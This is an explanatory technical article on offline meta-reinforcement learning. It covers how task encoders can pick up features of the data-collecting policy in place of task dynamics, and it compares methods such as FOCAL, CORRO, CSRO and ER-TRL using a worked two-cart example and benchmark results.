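# Separating task-relevant from spurious features in learned task representations for reinforcement learning

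## What does a task encoder read, and what makes a feature task-relevant or spurious?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. What it learns often fails when the environment changes. For example, a simulated robot that walks well may fall once its body gets heavier. Meta-reinforcement learning addresses this by training one agent on many related environments, so that it can adapt to a new one from a short record of experience. A common method compresses this record into a vector, called the task representation, which the agent uses to choose its actions. Ideally the vector encodes facts about the environment, such as the robot's weight. But it can also encode how the record was collected, which may change while the environment stays the same. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tried to separate these two kinds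 of information.

### Tasks, contexts and encoders

Researchers describe an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′, a reward function R(s, a), a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

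A task is one such MDP. *Towards an Information Theoretic Framework of Context-Based Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies families of tasks that share their states and actions and differ only in the environment dynamics T or the reward function R. The hidden quantities behind those differences, such as mass, friction or a target speed, are the task factors. The context is the set of transitions (s, a, r, s′) from which the agent has to infer which task it is in. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead uses "context" to mean the hidden parameter itself, such as the mass.

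Most current methods inherit their design from PEARL, an algorithm that Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019). The overview *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still ranks PEARL as the landmark among methods of its type. In PEARL, a task encoder maps the context to a task representation z, and a policy π(a | s, z) chooses actions from the state and z. For each transition, the encoder outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian over z, and PEARL multiplies these Gaussians. The combined mean is the average of the separate means, weighted by the inverse of their variances, and the combined variance shrinks with every transition. The order of the transitions doesn't affect the result, and it isn't needed, because in an MDP the unordered collection of transitions is enough to identify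 the dynamics and the reward.

A simulated two-legged robot whose weight varies illustrates the whole cycle. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Jeong, Shin and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the robot's mass and inertia by a factor between 0.44 and 2.25, so the heaviest body weighs about five times as much as the lightest. The state has 17 numbers, none of which gives the mass, and the action has 6. The reward increases with forward speed, adds 1 per step and subtracts a small penalty for effort. Suppose the factor is 1.5.

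PEARL starts with an empty context, so it draws a z at random from a fixed prior distribution and keeps it for a whole episode, in effect trying out a guess about the task. Each step produces a transition of 41 numbers (17 + 6 + 1 + 17). The encoder then turns the transitions into z. In Jeong and colleagues' version, a small network processes each transition separately, and a final layer squashes the average of its outputs into 20 numbers between −1 and 1. The mass shows up only in the relation between a transition's entries, because the same torque accelerates a heavier leg less. The policy then acts using z, so it can set torques that suit the heavier body. PEARL adds the new episode to the context and repeats the cycle, without changing any network weights.

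### The offline setting

PEARL gathers its training data by acting in the training tasks. Where trial and error is too expensive or endangers people, as in healthcare or driving, researchers use offline meta-reinforcement learning instead. The agent then learns from fixed datasets, one per task, each collected earlier by running a behaviour policy in that task.

Jeong and colleagues collect data in the usual way. They train a separate expert on each task for a million steps, save it at 19 points during training, and run each saved version for 50 episodes of 200 steps. This produces up to 190,000 transitions per task, ranging from middling to expert. Because each policy was trained only on the task where it collects data, the task and the policy that collected the data vary together throughout the training data.

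*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the learned policy can differ from the behaviour policies, so the contexts it meets at test time can differ from those in the training data. This is called context shift. Rakelly and colleagues had already addressed a milder form of it by feeding their encoder only recently collected data, so that training contexts would resemble test contexts. An offline learner cannot use this remedy because it cannot collect fresh data.

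*Disentangling Policy from Offline Task Representation Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2024) adds that the difficulty is worse when tasks differ in their dynamics. If only the reward differs, researchers can take a transition from one task and recompute its reward under another, so that the same states and actions appear under several tasks. Relabeling the next state requires a model of the dynamics, because the same action would move a heavier body to a different state.

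### One graph and two carts

A structural causal model writes each variable as a function of its direct causes and some noise. An arrow from each cause to its effect turns the equations into a graph. For offline meta-reinforcement learning the graph is small:

```
task                     →  behaviour policy
task, behaviour policy   →  behaviour part (s, a)
task, behaviour part     →  outcome part (s′, r)
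both parts (the context) →  z
```

Li and colleagues proposed dividing each transition into a behaviour part and an outcome part. The task and the behaviour policy both shape the context, but researchers want z to vary only with the task's dynamics and reward.

A toy example shows how a spurious feature can match a task-relevant one on the training data. A cart of mass m starts at rest, and a push of force a raises its speed from v to v′ = v + a/m. Two equally likely tasks have m = 1 and m = 2. The expert for the light cart pushes with force 1 and the expert for the heavy cart with force 2, so both carts gain speed 1. A force encoder outputs the push, z = a, while a ratio encoder divides the push by the gain in speed, z = a/(v′ − v), which equals the mass. On the training data, both encoders return 1 for the light cart and 2 for the heavy one. If the light cart's expert pushes the heavy cart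 instead, the force is 1 and the gain in speed is 0.5, so the force encoder incorrectly returns 1, while the ratio encoder still returns the correct mass, 2.

Mutual information measures how much knowing the representation z reduces uncertainty about the task M: I(z; M) = H(M) − H(M | z), where H is entropy in bits. With two equally likely tasks, H(M) = 1 bit. On the training data, I(z; M) is 1 bit for both encoders. If a single policy pushes both carts with force 1, I(z; M) drops to 0 bits for the force encoder and stays at 1 bit for the ratio encoder.

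Li and colleagues split the information that z carries about a context X with the chain rule:

I(z; X) = I(z; behaviour part) + I(z; outcome part | behaviour part)

The last term measures the information the outcome adds once the state and action are known. They call it the "primary causality" and the other term the "lesser causality". When a single policy pushes both carts, the ratio encoder's entire bit of information is in the last term, as it should be. In the original training data, though, the push already identifies the task, so the outcome adds nothing for either encoder. No measurement of z on those data can distinguish the good encoder from the bad one.

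The definition therefore has to refer to a change in the policy that collects the data. In causal inference, such a change is written with the do-operator, which the survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes among its foundations. The operation do(X = x) sets X to x regardless of its usual causes. Setting a different behaviour policy in this way changes how often each state and action occurs, but not the rule that produces s′ and r from s, a and the task. A feature of the context is task-relevant if its relation to the task still holds after this intervention, and spurious if it was associated with the task in training only because of the policy that collected the data. By this definition, the speed gained per unit of force is task-relevant and the force alone is spurious.

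The behaviour part also carries some information about the task, because when dynamics differ, the states an agent reaches depend partly on them. Under equal pushes, the light cart moves faster from the second step on, so even the speed at the start of a transition gives some information about mass, though what can be inferred from it depends on the earlier pushes. Li and colleagues keep this link in their graph but mark it as weak. Coverage also matters, because if a policy never pushes, both carts stand still and no encoder can recover the mass from that context.

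The third complication concerns the common phrase "independent of the behaviour policy". *Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2024) aims for a z with this property, and *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning* (2026) has a similar aim, judging by its title. For the carts, z cannot be literally independent of the behaviour policy in the training data, because any z that separates the two masses also separates the two experts. One can only require that z stay the same when the behaviour policy changes and the task does not.

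### Spurious features and distracting backgrounds

In a similar-looking but better-known robustness problem, an agent that learns from camera images may react to a video playing behind the robot. Benchmarks such as the Distracting Control Suite, which the zero-shot survey covers, test for this by changing object colours or the camera angle. Such a background is part of the observation but affects neither dynamics nor reward, so an agent loses nothing by ignoring it. It can do harm even when there is only one task.

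A task encoder cannot ignore the action. The ratio encoder needs the force to interpret the gain in speed, and the policy needs the state to act. The force becomes a spurious feature when the encoder uses it as a label for the task, a pattern that exists only across datasets. The two problems can overlap, for instance if every training task had its own background. They mostly don't in the robot benchmarks below, because the agent receives joint angles and velocities rather than images.

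### The usual benchmarks

Nearly all the evidence comes from robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Some task families vary only the goal, and others vary only the physics. The rewards and ranges here come from Jeong and colleagues.

| Benchmark | What differs between tasks | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ant-Dir (four-legged robot) | target heading, anywhere on the circle | speed along the heading, plus 1, minus costs for effort and contact forces |
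| Half-Cheetah-Vel (two-legged runner) | target speed v*, from 0.1 to 4.0 | −\|v − v*\|, minus a cost for effort |
| Hopper-Params (one leg), Walker-Params (two legs) | mass and inertia, or ground friction, times 0.44 to 2.25 | forward speed, plus 1, minus a cost for effort |

Task families with the same or nearly the same name differ between papers. Rakelly and colleagues randomise several physical parameters of the walker at once, whereas Jeong and colleagues vary mass in one benchmark and friction in another. Jeong and colleagues also vary the encoder's input, leaving s′ out of the context in the goal-changing families, where it carries no information about the task, and including it when the dynamics change. The families are small. The PEARL experiments use 100 training and 30 test tasks for Half-Cheetah-Vel and 40 and 10 for the walker, and both later papers use 20 training tasks per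 family.

### Four kinds of test

The easiest test uses held-out tasks from the training range, such as a walker whose mass lies between two masses used in training. Rakelly and colleagues test this way, drawing training and test tasks from the same distribution.

A harder test uses values outside the training range. Jeong and colleagues train on mass factors from 0.66 to 1.52 and test on factors from 0.44 to 0.53 and from 1.95 to 2.25.

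Testing on new combinations of seen values requires at least two varying factors. In the zero-shot survey's example, training varies either friction or gravity between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines two values that were seen in training, but never together. A benchmark that varies only mass cannot include this test, although it is the natural one for a representation that is supposed to keep factors separate.

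The last kind changes the policy that collects the context but keeps the same range of tasks. For each test task, Li and colleagues collect contexts with the saved behaviour policies of all the tasks, then average the returns obtained with those contexts.

Papers use "out-of-distribution" for more than one of these. In Li and colleagues' main experiments, it refers to the collecting policies. In *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025), it refers to tasks from outside the training distribution. The difference matters when reading results, because a test on new tasks may not reveal a spurious encoder. For example, if the force encoder is given a new cart of mass 1.5 and a context from that cart's own expert, who pushes with force 1.5, it returns the right answer, 1.5.

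## Why does an encoder trained only to predict pick up spurious features?

Training adjusts an encoder so that its output z helps with some prediction on the training data. The encoder can use any feature that helps, including one that would stop helping under a different behaviour policy. Offline datasets contain many such features, because each task's data is collected by its own policies, and the actions a policy tends to take can identify the task as accurately as the task's physics can. Jeong and colleagues call these features "behavior-policy shortcuts" and credit most of the field's recent progress to encoders that suppress them. How much a shortcut helps depends on what the encoder has to predict.

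### Three training signals

In task discrimination, the encoder has to give similar vectors to transitions from the same dataset and different vectors to transitions from different datasets. Li, Yang and Luo (2020), in *FOCAL*, introduced the best-known loss of this kind. For two representations zᵢ and zⱼ, the loss is

```
same task:         ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²
different tasks:   β / (‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ⁿ + ε)
```

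β weights the second line, ε is a small number that prevents division by zero, and n is 1 or 2 in the experiments. The first line pulls representations of the same task together, while the second pushes those of different tasks apart, most strongly when they are close.

The inverse power matters because maximising squared distances can merge tasks. Suppose four tasks have to fit on a line from −1 to 1. With two tasks at each end, the squared distances over all six pairs add up to 16. Even spacing keeps all four tasks apart, but the total is only about 8.9. On Half-Cheetah-Vel, Li, Yang and Luo measured the share of pairs of vectors from different tasks that lay further apart than random pairs would on average. It was 86% with the inverse-square loss and 51% with squared distance.

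This loss labels each transition only by the dataset it came from and has no term for the next state or the reward. The justification for it is an assumption called task-transition correspondence. Under this assumption, the environments are deterministic, and any two different tasks produce a different next state or reward for every state and action. A single transition is then enough, in principle, to identify the task. The two carts from the previous section satisfy this assumption for any push above zero, yet the encoder that outputs only the force gets a perfect training score. Training can therefore find a bad encoder even though the assumption guarantees that a good one exists.

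In full reconstruction, a decoder network is trained to rebuild the entire transition from z, including the action. Encoding which actions the policy took therefore lowers the loss, even when this information is irrelevant to the task.

In outcome prediction, the decoder receives the state, the action and z, and predicts only the next state and reward. Since the decoder already has the action, repeating it in z no longer helps in itself. VariBAD, an online method that Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar (2020) adapted to offline data in *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration*, works roughly this way. Its encoder sees an episode up to some step, and its decoder models the states and rewards of the whole episode given the actions. More recently, *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* takes a similar approach, training the encoder by predicting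 rewards and compressed future states without reconstructing the states themselves.

### The carts with overlapping pushes

In the cart example, the experts always pushed the light cart with force 1 and the heavy cart with force 2. The force encoder and the ratio encoder therefore gave the same output on every training transition, so any loss computed from their outputs is the same for both. Outcome prediction has an additional problem here, because the gain in speed is always 1 and the decoder can predict it without z.

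In real datasets, the experts' actions usually overlap to some extent. Suppose each expert uses its usual push 80% of the time and the other expert's push 20% of the time. The light cart gains speed 2 from a push of 2, and the heavy cart gains 0.5 from a push of 1. An 80/20 choice has an entropy of 0.722 bits, so the force alone now gives 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits about the mass. Once the force is known, the gain in speed determines the mass and adds the remaining 0.722 bits.

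It helps to add a third encoder, the speed encoder, which outputs only the gain in speed. For an encoder that sees one transition, the information in z comes to the following numbers of bits:

| Encoder | About the task | About the whole transition | About its outcome, given its force | About the outcome of another transition from the same task, given that one's force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.278 | 1 | 0 | 0.18 |
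| Ratio | 1 | 1 | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| Speed | 0.2 | 0.922 | 0.722 | 0.14 |

Full reconstruction favours neither the force encoder nor the ratio encoder, even though the pushes now overlap, because each encoder preserves one bit of information about the transition. Task discrimination, however, favours the ratio encoder, which scores 1 bit compared with 0.278 bits for the force encoder.

In outcome prediction, an encoder's performance depends on which transition the decoder has to predict. If the decoder predicts the transition the encoder has just seen, the speed encoder can copy the answer into z and do as well as the ratio encoder. Its z still contains little information about the mass, because a gain of 1 is equally likely for either cart. Predicting a different transition from the same task removes most of the advantage of copying. The force encoder still improves prediction by 0.18 bits,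 because its estimate of the mass is right more often than not.

This effect grows with the length of the context. Task encoders usually combine many transitions, and with 25 of them, guessing the expert from the more frequent push is wrong in only about one in 2,700 contexts. The average force is then close to 1.2 for the light cart and 1.8 for the heavy one. An encoder that outputs this average can distinguish the training tasks almost perfectly, and a decoder can use it to predict new outcomes almost as well. So outcome prediction can also reward a spurious feature, because any feature that identifies the task helps to predict its outcomes.

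### How researchers noticed the problem

Li, Vuong and colleagues believed they were the first to point out that task inference can learn the wrong correlation from such data (*Multi-task Batch Reinforcement Learning with Metric Learning*, 2019). They trained a separate offline policy for each task, then distilled these policies into one network with a task encoder by training the network to imitate them all. The separate policies worked well and the imitation loss went down, but the combined policy performed poorly, even on the training tasks. When the tasks were different running directions, the agent often ran the wrong way.

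They argue that the encoder had learned to ignore the rewards. At test time the agent began with random actions, and the encoder matched them to whichever training dataset contained similar states and actions. In their example, an agent must walk from the origin to one of two goals, and the training data for each goal cover a separate region. If the agent explores the region belonging to goal 2, the encoder infers goal 2, regardless of the rewards the agent received.

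When the datasets don't overlap, states and actions are enough to identify which policy to copy, so the network can imitate it without learning what Li, Vuong and colleagues call the "correct but more complex dependency" on rewards. Online training tends to correct this mistake, because an agent that pursues the wrong goal collects states and actions that previously appeared only under another task, and the datasets begin to overlap. This can't happen offline, where the agent collects no new data.

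Dorfman and colleagues approached the problem from the data instead of the loss. They describe MDP ambiguity, which occurs when a single environment, combined with two different policies, could have produced the data of two different tasks. Suppose one agent always walks to a reward on the left and another always walks to a reward on the right. The data could come from two tasks with one reward each, or from one task with both rewards. Even infinite data from the same policies would not resolve the ambiguity.

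Whether data are ambiguous depends on which environments we consider possible. For the carts with fully separate pushes, an environment in which every push adds exactly 1 to the speed would explain both datasets, so they are ambiguous. If we allow only environments that obey v′ = v + a/m, no single mass fits both datasets, and the ambiguity disappears. A general neural network isn't restricted to that equation.

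Dorfman and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for identifiability that needs no such restriction. For every pair of tasks, some state and action must appear in both datasets and lead to a different reward or different next-state probabilities. The 80/20 cart data meet this condition, since both pushes occur with both masses, yet the average-force encoder still predicts almost perfectly on them. Identifiable data make it possible to learn the right encoder, but the wrong one can still have a low prediction error.

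Changes in dynamics need not cause ambiguity. If a walking robot's shape varies between tasks, the change affects nearly every step, and all successful walkers visit similar states. Inserting a peg into a hole whose position varies is harder, because each expert visits only the hole in its own task. Dorfman and colleagues' experiments fit this distinction. Running each task's policy in the other tasks as well, or relabelling rewards where only the reward differed, helped greatly in domains where the informative states didn't overlap and had little effect elsewhere. In one domain, the goal lay somewhere on a semicircle, and without relabelling the agent inferred that the reward was at the first point it had visited on the semicircle.

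If the two carts shared the same policies, both would receive each push equally often, and the force alone would carry no information about the mass, however long the context. But this requires new data when the dynamics differ, so it suits people who have not yet collected their datasets.

Jia and colleagues used trained networks to produce a case similar to the carts. Their training tasks were a simulated pendulum under normal and doubled gravity, with data collected by policies whose returns were 100 and 50, respectively. They then tested agents under normal gravity, but with a context from a policy whose return was 50. Most existing methods performed poorly. Jia and colleagues also measured how close the test representations lay to those of each training task. FOCAL's representations were much less clearly on the normal-gravity side than those from their own method, which adds simulated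 data from other policies. Apparently, the representations had come to identify the task partly by the skill of the policy that collected the data.

### Where UNICORN's theorem applies

Li, Zhang and colleagues tried to place the existing losses in one framework, which they named UNICORN. It builds on the chain-rule split of I(z; X) given earlier. Their central theorem places the information about the task M between two quantities, "up to a constant":

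I(z; outcome part | behaviour part) ≤ I(z; M) ≤ I(z; X)

FOCAL's loss corresponds to the upper bound. CORRO, which contrasts the outcomes that different tasks would produce from the same state and action, corresponds to the lower bound. CSRO falls between the two. It adds to FOCAL's loss a penalty on the information that z shares with the behaviour part.

This would explain why FOCAL is fragile. Raising an upper bound on I(z; M) may only add information about the behaviour policy, whereas raising a lower bound pushes I(z; M) up. The explanation is attractive, and the 80/20 carts are simple enough to test it on.

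The upper bound holds exactly because z is computed from the context, so it cannot contain more information about the task than about the context. In the table, each entry for the task is no larger than the entry for the whole transition.

The lower bound is less secure. It holds for the force encoder (0 ≤ 0.278) and the ratio encoder (0.722 ≤ 1), but the speed encoder would require 0.722 ≤ 0.2. The phrase "up to a constant" is what saves the theorem. Its proof drops several terms that depend on the dataset and not on the encoder, which is legitimate when one only wants to know where a loss has its minimum. It also requires the dataset to stay fixed, so the argument is limited to the offline setting. With the dropped terms restored, the inequality becomes

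I(z; M) ≥ I(z; outcome part | behaviour part) − H(outcome part | behaviour part)

For the speed encoder this gives 0.2 ≥ 0.722 − 0.722 = 0, which is true but unhelpful. With discrete outcomes, the information z carries about the outcome can't exceed the outcome's entropy, so the right-hand side is never above zero, and mutual information is never negative anyway. An encoder can therefore maximize the supposed lower bound and still carry little information about the task, as the speed encoder does. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeats the theorem without "up to a constant", and the speed encoder is a counterexample to that version.

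FOCAL also matches the upper bound only loosely. The proof derives a contrastive loss from *Provably Improved Context-Based Offline Meta-RL with Attention and Contrastive Learning* (2021), then treats it as equivalent to FOCAL's distance loss because both pull encodings of the same task together and push those of different tasks apart. On the 80/20 carts, the force and ratio encoders have the same I(z; X), 1 bit, but FOCAL's loss is lower for the ratio encoder. The force encoder gives different outputs to two transitions from the same cart 32% of the time, and identical outputs to two transitions from different carts equally often, and the loss penalises both. In this example, FOCAL behaves more like an attempt to maximise I(z; M) itself.

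Even I(z; M) is not a safe target, because the force encoder reaches the maximum of 1 bit when the pushes are fully separate. The theorem concerns information under the training distribution, while robustness depends on what happens after the behaviour policy changes. The split into behaviour and outcome is still useful for describing what an encoder has learned, but it doesn't show that any of these losses will find the task-relevant feature.

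Researchers often combine outcome prediction with task discrimination. Qian and colleagues train a model to predict future compressed states and add FOCAL's loss, because good predictions do not guarantee well-separated tasks. Li, Zhang and colleagues use a similar combination in the self-supervised version of UNICORN. On Ant-Dir, the version with outcome prediction alone had a return of 220 with familiar contexts and 200 with contexts from other tasks' policies. With FOCAL's loss added, the returns were 267 and 236. One reason the combination could help is that an encoder like the speed encoder, which predicts outcomes it has already seen, would do badly on a loss that requires the same z throughout a task.

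### When the behaviour part carries real information

The behaviour part depends partly on the task when tasks have different dynamics. Li, Zhang and colleagues make the same exception for tasks with different starting states. Some of this evidence holds under any policy.

Suppose no policy can push a cart with a force above 2. Starting from rest, the light cart can reach speed 2 after one push, but the heavy cart can reach at most 1. A second transition that begins at speed 2 must therefore come from the light cart, regardless of the policy. This evidence is entirely in the behaviour part, and it is task-relevant. But either cart could have reached a starting speed of 1, so any guess about the mass from that speed depends on which policy pushed the cart.

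This makes it risky to remove all information that z shares with the behaviour part. In the 80/20 data, even the ratio encoder shares 0.278 bits with the force, because heavy carts usually receive stronger pushes. If z had to be independent of the force, it could hold at most 0.722 bits about the mass, too few to always distinguish the two carts. The ratio encoder is the best one because it works under every policy that pushes the cart, yet it would fail an independence test on the training data.

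The measured damage from context shift also varies more than the theory suggests. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested FOCAL with contexts from the usual policies and from policies trained on other tasks:

| Benchmark | Familiar policies | Other tasks' policies |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah-Dir (run forwards or backwards) | 1186 | 861 |
| Ant-Dir | 217 | 173 |
| Hopper-Param | 302 | 297 |
| Walker-Param | 308 | 286 |

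FOCAL lost 27% and 20% of its return in the two families where the goal changes, but only 2% and 7% where the dynamics change. The Walker-Param difference is also far smaller than the spread between training runs, which was above 90. These datasets contained everything from random to expert behaviour, so the overlap between tasks was probably large. But overlap cannot be the whole explanation, because on Ant-Dir data collected only by experts, where the shortcut should be strongest, FOCAL scored 229 with familiar policies and 246 with the others.

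Jia and colleagues limited the data to between one and five policies per task and varied the gravity or joint damping of four robots. Averaged over their 21 task sets, FOCAL's return was 2,232 when the agent collected its own context and 2,042 when an unfamiliar policy collected it. Return fell by an average of 9% with one training policy per task, 13% with three and 3% with five, so the drop didn't shrink steadily as the data became more varied. The comparison probably understates the problem, because an agent's own context also differs from the training data. Still, a spurious feature that is possible in theory may reduce a trained agent's return by anything from almost nothing to a large part.

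### A related problem in supervised meta-learning

Spurious features also arise in meta-learning without a behaviour policy. *Hacking Task Confounder in Meta-Learning* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2023) studies image classification, where each task is to tell a few kinds of object apart using a few labelled examples. It uses MAML, a method that learns starting weights from which a network can adapt to a new task in a few training steps.

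For a pair of tasks, they divided the second-task loss of a network first trained on the other task by the loss of a network without that training. A ratio above 1 means the earlier training did harm. They drew 300 training and 100 test tasks from the miniImageNet image dataset and found harmful pairs throughout training, although transfer became more positive over time.

Wang and colleagues attribute the harm to what they call a task confounder. Suppose colour matters in one task and shape in another. A model that learns both tasks together has access to both features, so if the two tasks' labels are correlated, it can use colour to help predict labels that only shape determines. They prove a version of this for two binary tasks with no causal features in common. For each task, the best joint classifier gives weight to the other task's features unless the labels are uncorrelated, and with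 limited data it may do so even then.

Wang and colleagues' account and offline meta-reinforcement learning both involve a feature that predicts well in training without causing the thing predicted. In Wang and colleagues' account, the misleading feature is a cause in another task, whereas the carts' force misleads because of who collected the data. The experiment also has other possible explanations. Two tasks can harm each other because they need different weights, which would also produce a loss ratio above 1.

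## How do invariance objectives remove traces of the policy that collected the data?

An invariance objective trains the encoder to keep z the same when the behaviour policy changes but the task does not. Offline datasets seldom contain such a change because each task has its own data-collection policies, so every method has to approximate it. Later methods borrow losses from the methods of 2022 to 2024 and use those methods as baselines.

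The two-cart example shows how well each approximation works. The ratio encoder outputs the mass, the force encoder the push, and the speed encoder the gain in speed. Each expert either always pushes with its own force (separate) or pushes with the other's force a fifth of the time (80/20).

### Comparing outcomes at the same state and action

If two tasks start from the same state and receive the same action, a systematic difference in the outcome must come from the task. Yuan and Lu (2022), in *Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, built a method called CORRO on this idea. Its encoder turns each transition into a vector of its own, and a further layer combines these vectors into a weighted average. To train the encoder, CORRO takes a transition x with vector z, another transition from the same dataset with vector z′, and altered copies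 of x in which another task's outcome replaces the real one. Each altered copy has a vector z*. The encoder maximises

```
log [ exp S(z, z′) / ( exp S(z, z′) + Σ exp S(z, z*) ) ]
```

S is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite vectors to 1 for vectors that point the same way. The sum covers the other training tasks.

Suppose we knew the true outcomes for the carts. A push of 1 adds 1 to the light cart's speed, and in the altered copy it adds 0.5. The force encoder gives the original and the altered copy the same vector, so the fraction inside the logarithm cannot exceed 0.5. The ratio encoder can reach 0.88 by giving the two masses opposite vectors. The altered copies therefore let us distinguish the two encoders even with separate pushes, where no measurement on the original data could.

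The loss still does not rule out the speed encoder, which gives a gain of 1 one vector and every other gain the opposite vector. With separate pushes, both carts always gain 1 in the real data, and only the altered copies gain 0.5 or 2. The speed encoder therefore also reaches 0.88, even though its z is the same for both carts. The loss rewards z for recording the information the outcome adds once the action is known, and the speed encoder records that. It is also the counterexample to a literal reading of Li and colleagues' lower bound. With 80/20 pushes this encoding fails, because the light cart sometimes gains 1 and sometimes 2, and both gains need the same vector.

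Making the altered copies is harder, since the true outcomes aren't available offline. Yuan and Lu offer two substitutes. One is a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), a network that takes a state, an action and some random numbers and generates a plausible reward and next state. They train it on all the datasets pooled, so that different random numbers should produce different tasks' outcomes. The other substitute adds random noise to the reward, which makes sense only if the tasks differ only in reward, so the CVAE is the remaining option for tasks with different dynamics.

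The CVAE reproduces whatever the pooled data contain. With 80/20 pushes, four out of five transitions with a push of 1 come from the light cart, so four out of five outcomes generated for that push are light-cart outcomes, even though they are supposed to represent other tasks. With separate pushes, all the generated outcomes are light-cart outcomes. Yuan and Lu report that the CVAE collapses into predicting a single outcome when states and actions hardly overlap between tasks. They saw this in Point-Robot, a simple navigation task in which each behaviour policy heads for its own goal. CORRO scored −5.19 there with reward noise and −9.41 with the CVAE, compared with about −5 for an optimal policy and about −9 for a random one.

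Experiments on Half-Cheetah-Vel show which parts of the method matter. Returns closer to zero are better. "Unfamiliar" contexts come from policies trained on arbitrary other tasks.

| Encoder training | Familiar contexts | Unfamiliar contexts |
|---|---|---|
| CORRO, outcomes from the CVAE | −33.7 | −89.7 |
| CORRO, reward noise | −34.3 | −84.5 |
| CORRO, outcomes from a separate model of each task | −40.8 | −245.3 |
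| CORRO, real transitions from other tasks, with unmatched states and actions | −34.1 | −97.6 |
| FOCAL | −38.0 | −204.1 |
| FOCAL with CORRO's type of loss | −41.9 | −208.2 |

Comparing transitions with the same state and action is the principled part of CORRO, but it explains little of the method's robustness on this benchmark. It improved the return under unfamiliar contexts by only 8 to 13 points. Most of CORRO's advantage over FOCAL remained without any matching, and giving FOCAL the same type of loss did not help. Yuan and Lu attribute the difference to CORRO encoding single transitions, whereas their version of FOCAL encodes whole trajectories. A single transition reveals less about the policy than a long sequence of its choices.

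### Penalising what z reveals about the policy

A more direct approach is to measure how much z reveals about the behaviour policy and add that amount to the loss. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context Shift Reduction for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, did this in a method called CSRO. Because each of their tasks has only one data-collecting policy, they had no separate description of the policy to work with, so they let the state and action stand in for it. The loss is FOCAL's loss plus λ times a penalty:

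```
penalty = average over i of [ log q(zᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ) − average over j of log q(zⱼ | sᵢ, aᵢ) ]
```

Here q is an extra network that learns to predict a transition's vector from its state and action alone. The penalty is high when z contains much information about the state and action, because q then assigns the matching vector zᵢ a much higher likelihood than the others. It falls to zero when z contains no such information and q predicts all the vectors equally well. The encoder and q train against each other. When q is accurate, the penalty is an upper bound on I(z; s, a), so lowering the penalty also lowers the information.

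For the carts, the amount of information z shares with the force depends on whether we pool the two carts or look at each one separately. In bits per transition:

| Encoder | 80/20, pooled | 80/20, within each cart | Separate, pooled | Separate, within each cart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | 1 | 0.722 | 1 | 0 |
| Ratio | 0.278 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Speed | 0.2 | 0.722 | 0 | 0 |

With pooled 80/20 data, the penalty steers training away from the force encoder. But it also penalizes the ratio encoder for the 0.278 bits it shares with the force, even though that encoder's output never changes with the policy. The speed encoder gets the smallest penalty and is the worst at identifying the mass. FOCAL's term has to offset the speed encoder's lower penalty, and it can with a moderate λ.

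Making the encoder's output fully independent of the force would remove even more information than the earlier limit of 0.722 bits suggests. On the 80/20 data, such an encoder can hold at most 0.4 bits about the mass per transition. To reach that limit, it would use every unusual push but ignore three quarters of the usual ones, which amounts to rebalancing the data. A long context makes up for the loss, because some of its 25 transitions will almost certainly be usable. With separate pushes, nothing makes up for the loss, because the force equals the mass, so a z that is independent of the force is also independent of the mass.

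The columns for each cart on its own suggest that a better penalty would compare zᵢ and zⱼ only within the same task. It would not penalise the ratio encoder, whose outputs within a task are identical, but the force encoder would still incur a penalty of 0.722 bits on the 80/20 data. Gao and colleagues' formula could be read this way, because it averages over tasks outside the comparison, but they describe the aim as minimising the information between z and the state and action. With separate pushes, the within-task penalty neither helps nor harms, because each expert never varies its push.

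Besides the penalty, Gao and colleagues change how the agent collects context. In PEARL, the agent first acts on a random z, so the first context already reflects a guess about the task. To avoid this, the agent in CSRO starts with random actions and only then uses the z it has inferred.

Nakhaeinezhadfard, Scannell and Pajarinen use a different measure of the same influence in *Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, ER-TRL, starts from the identity

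```
I(z; behaviour policy) = H(behaviour policy) − H(behaviour policy | z)
```

The encoder cannot affect the first term on the right, so minimising the information means maximising the last term, which measures how unpredictable the policy's actions remain once z is known. To estimate this term, ER-TRL trains a generative adversarial network (GAN). The generator takes the state, z and random noise and outputs an action, while the discriminator is trained to distinguish these actions from the real ones in the dataset. As the generator improves, its actions resemble those of the behaviour policy more closely. ER-TRL then computes the covariance matrix Σ of the generated actions and adds −½ log det Σ to the encoder's loss, which also includes FOCAL's loss. The added term falls as the actions for a given z become more varied.

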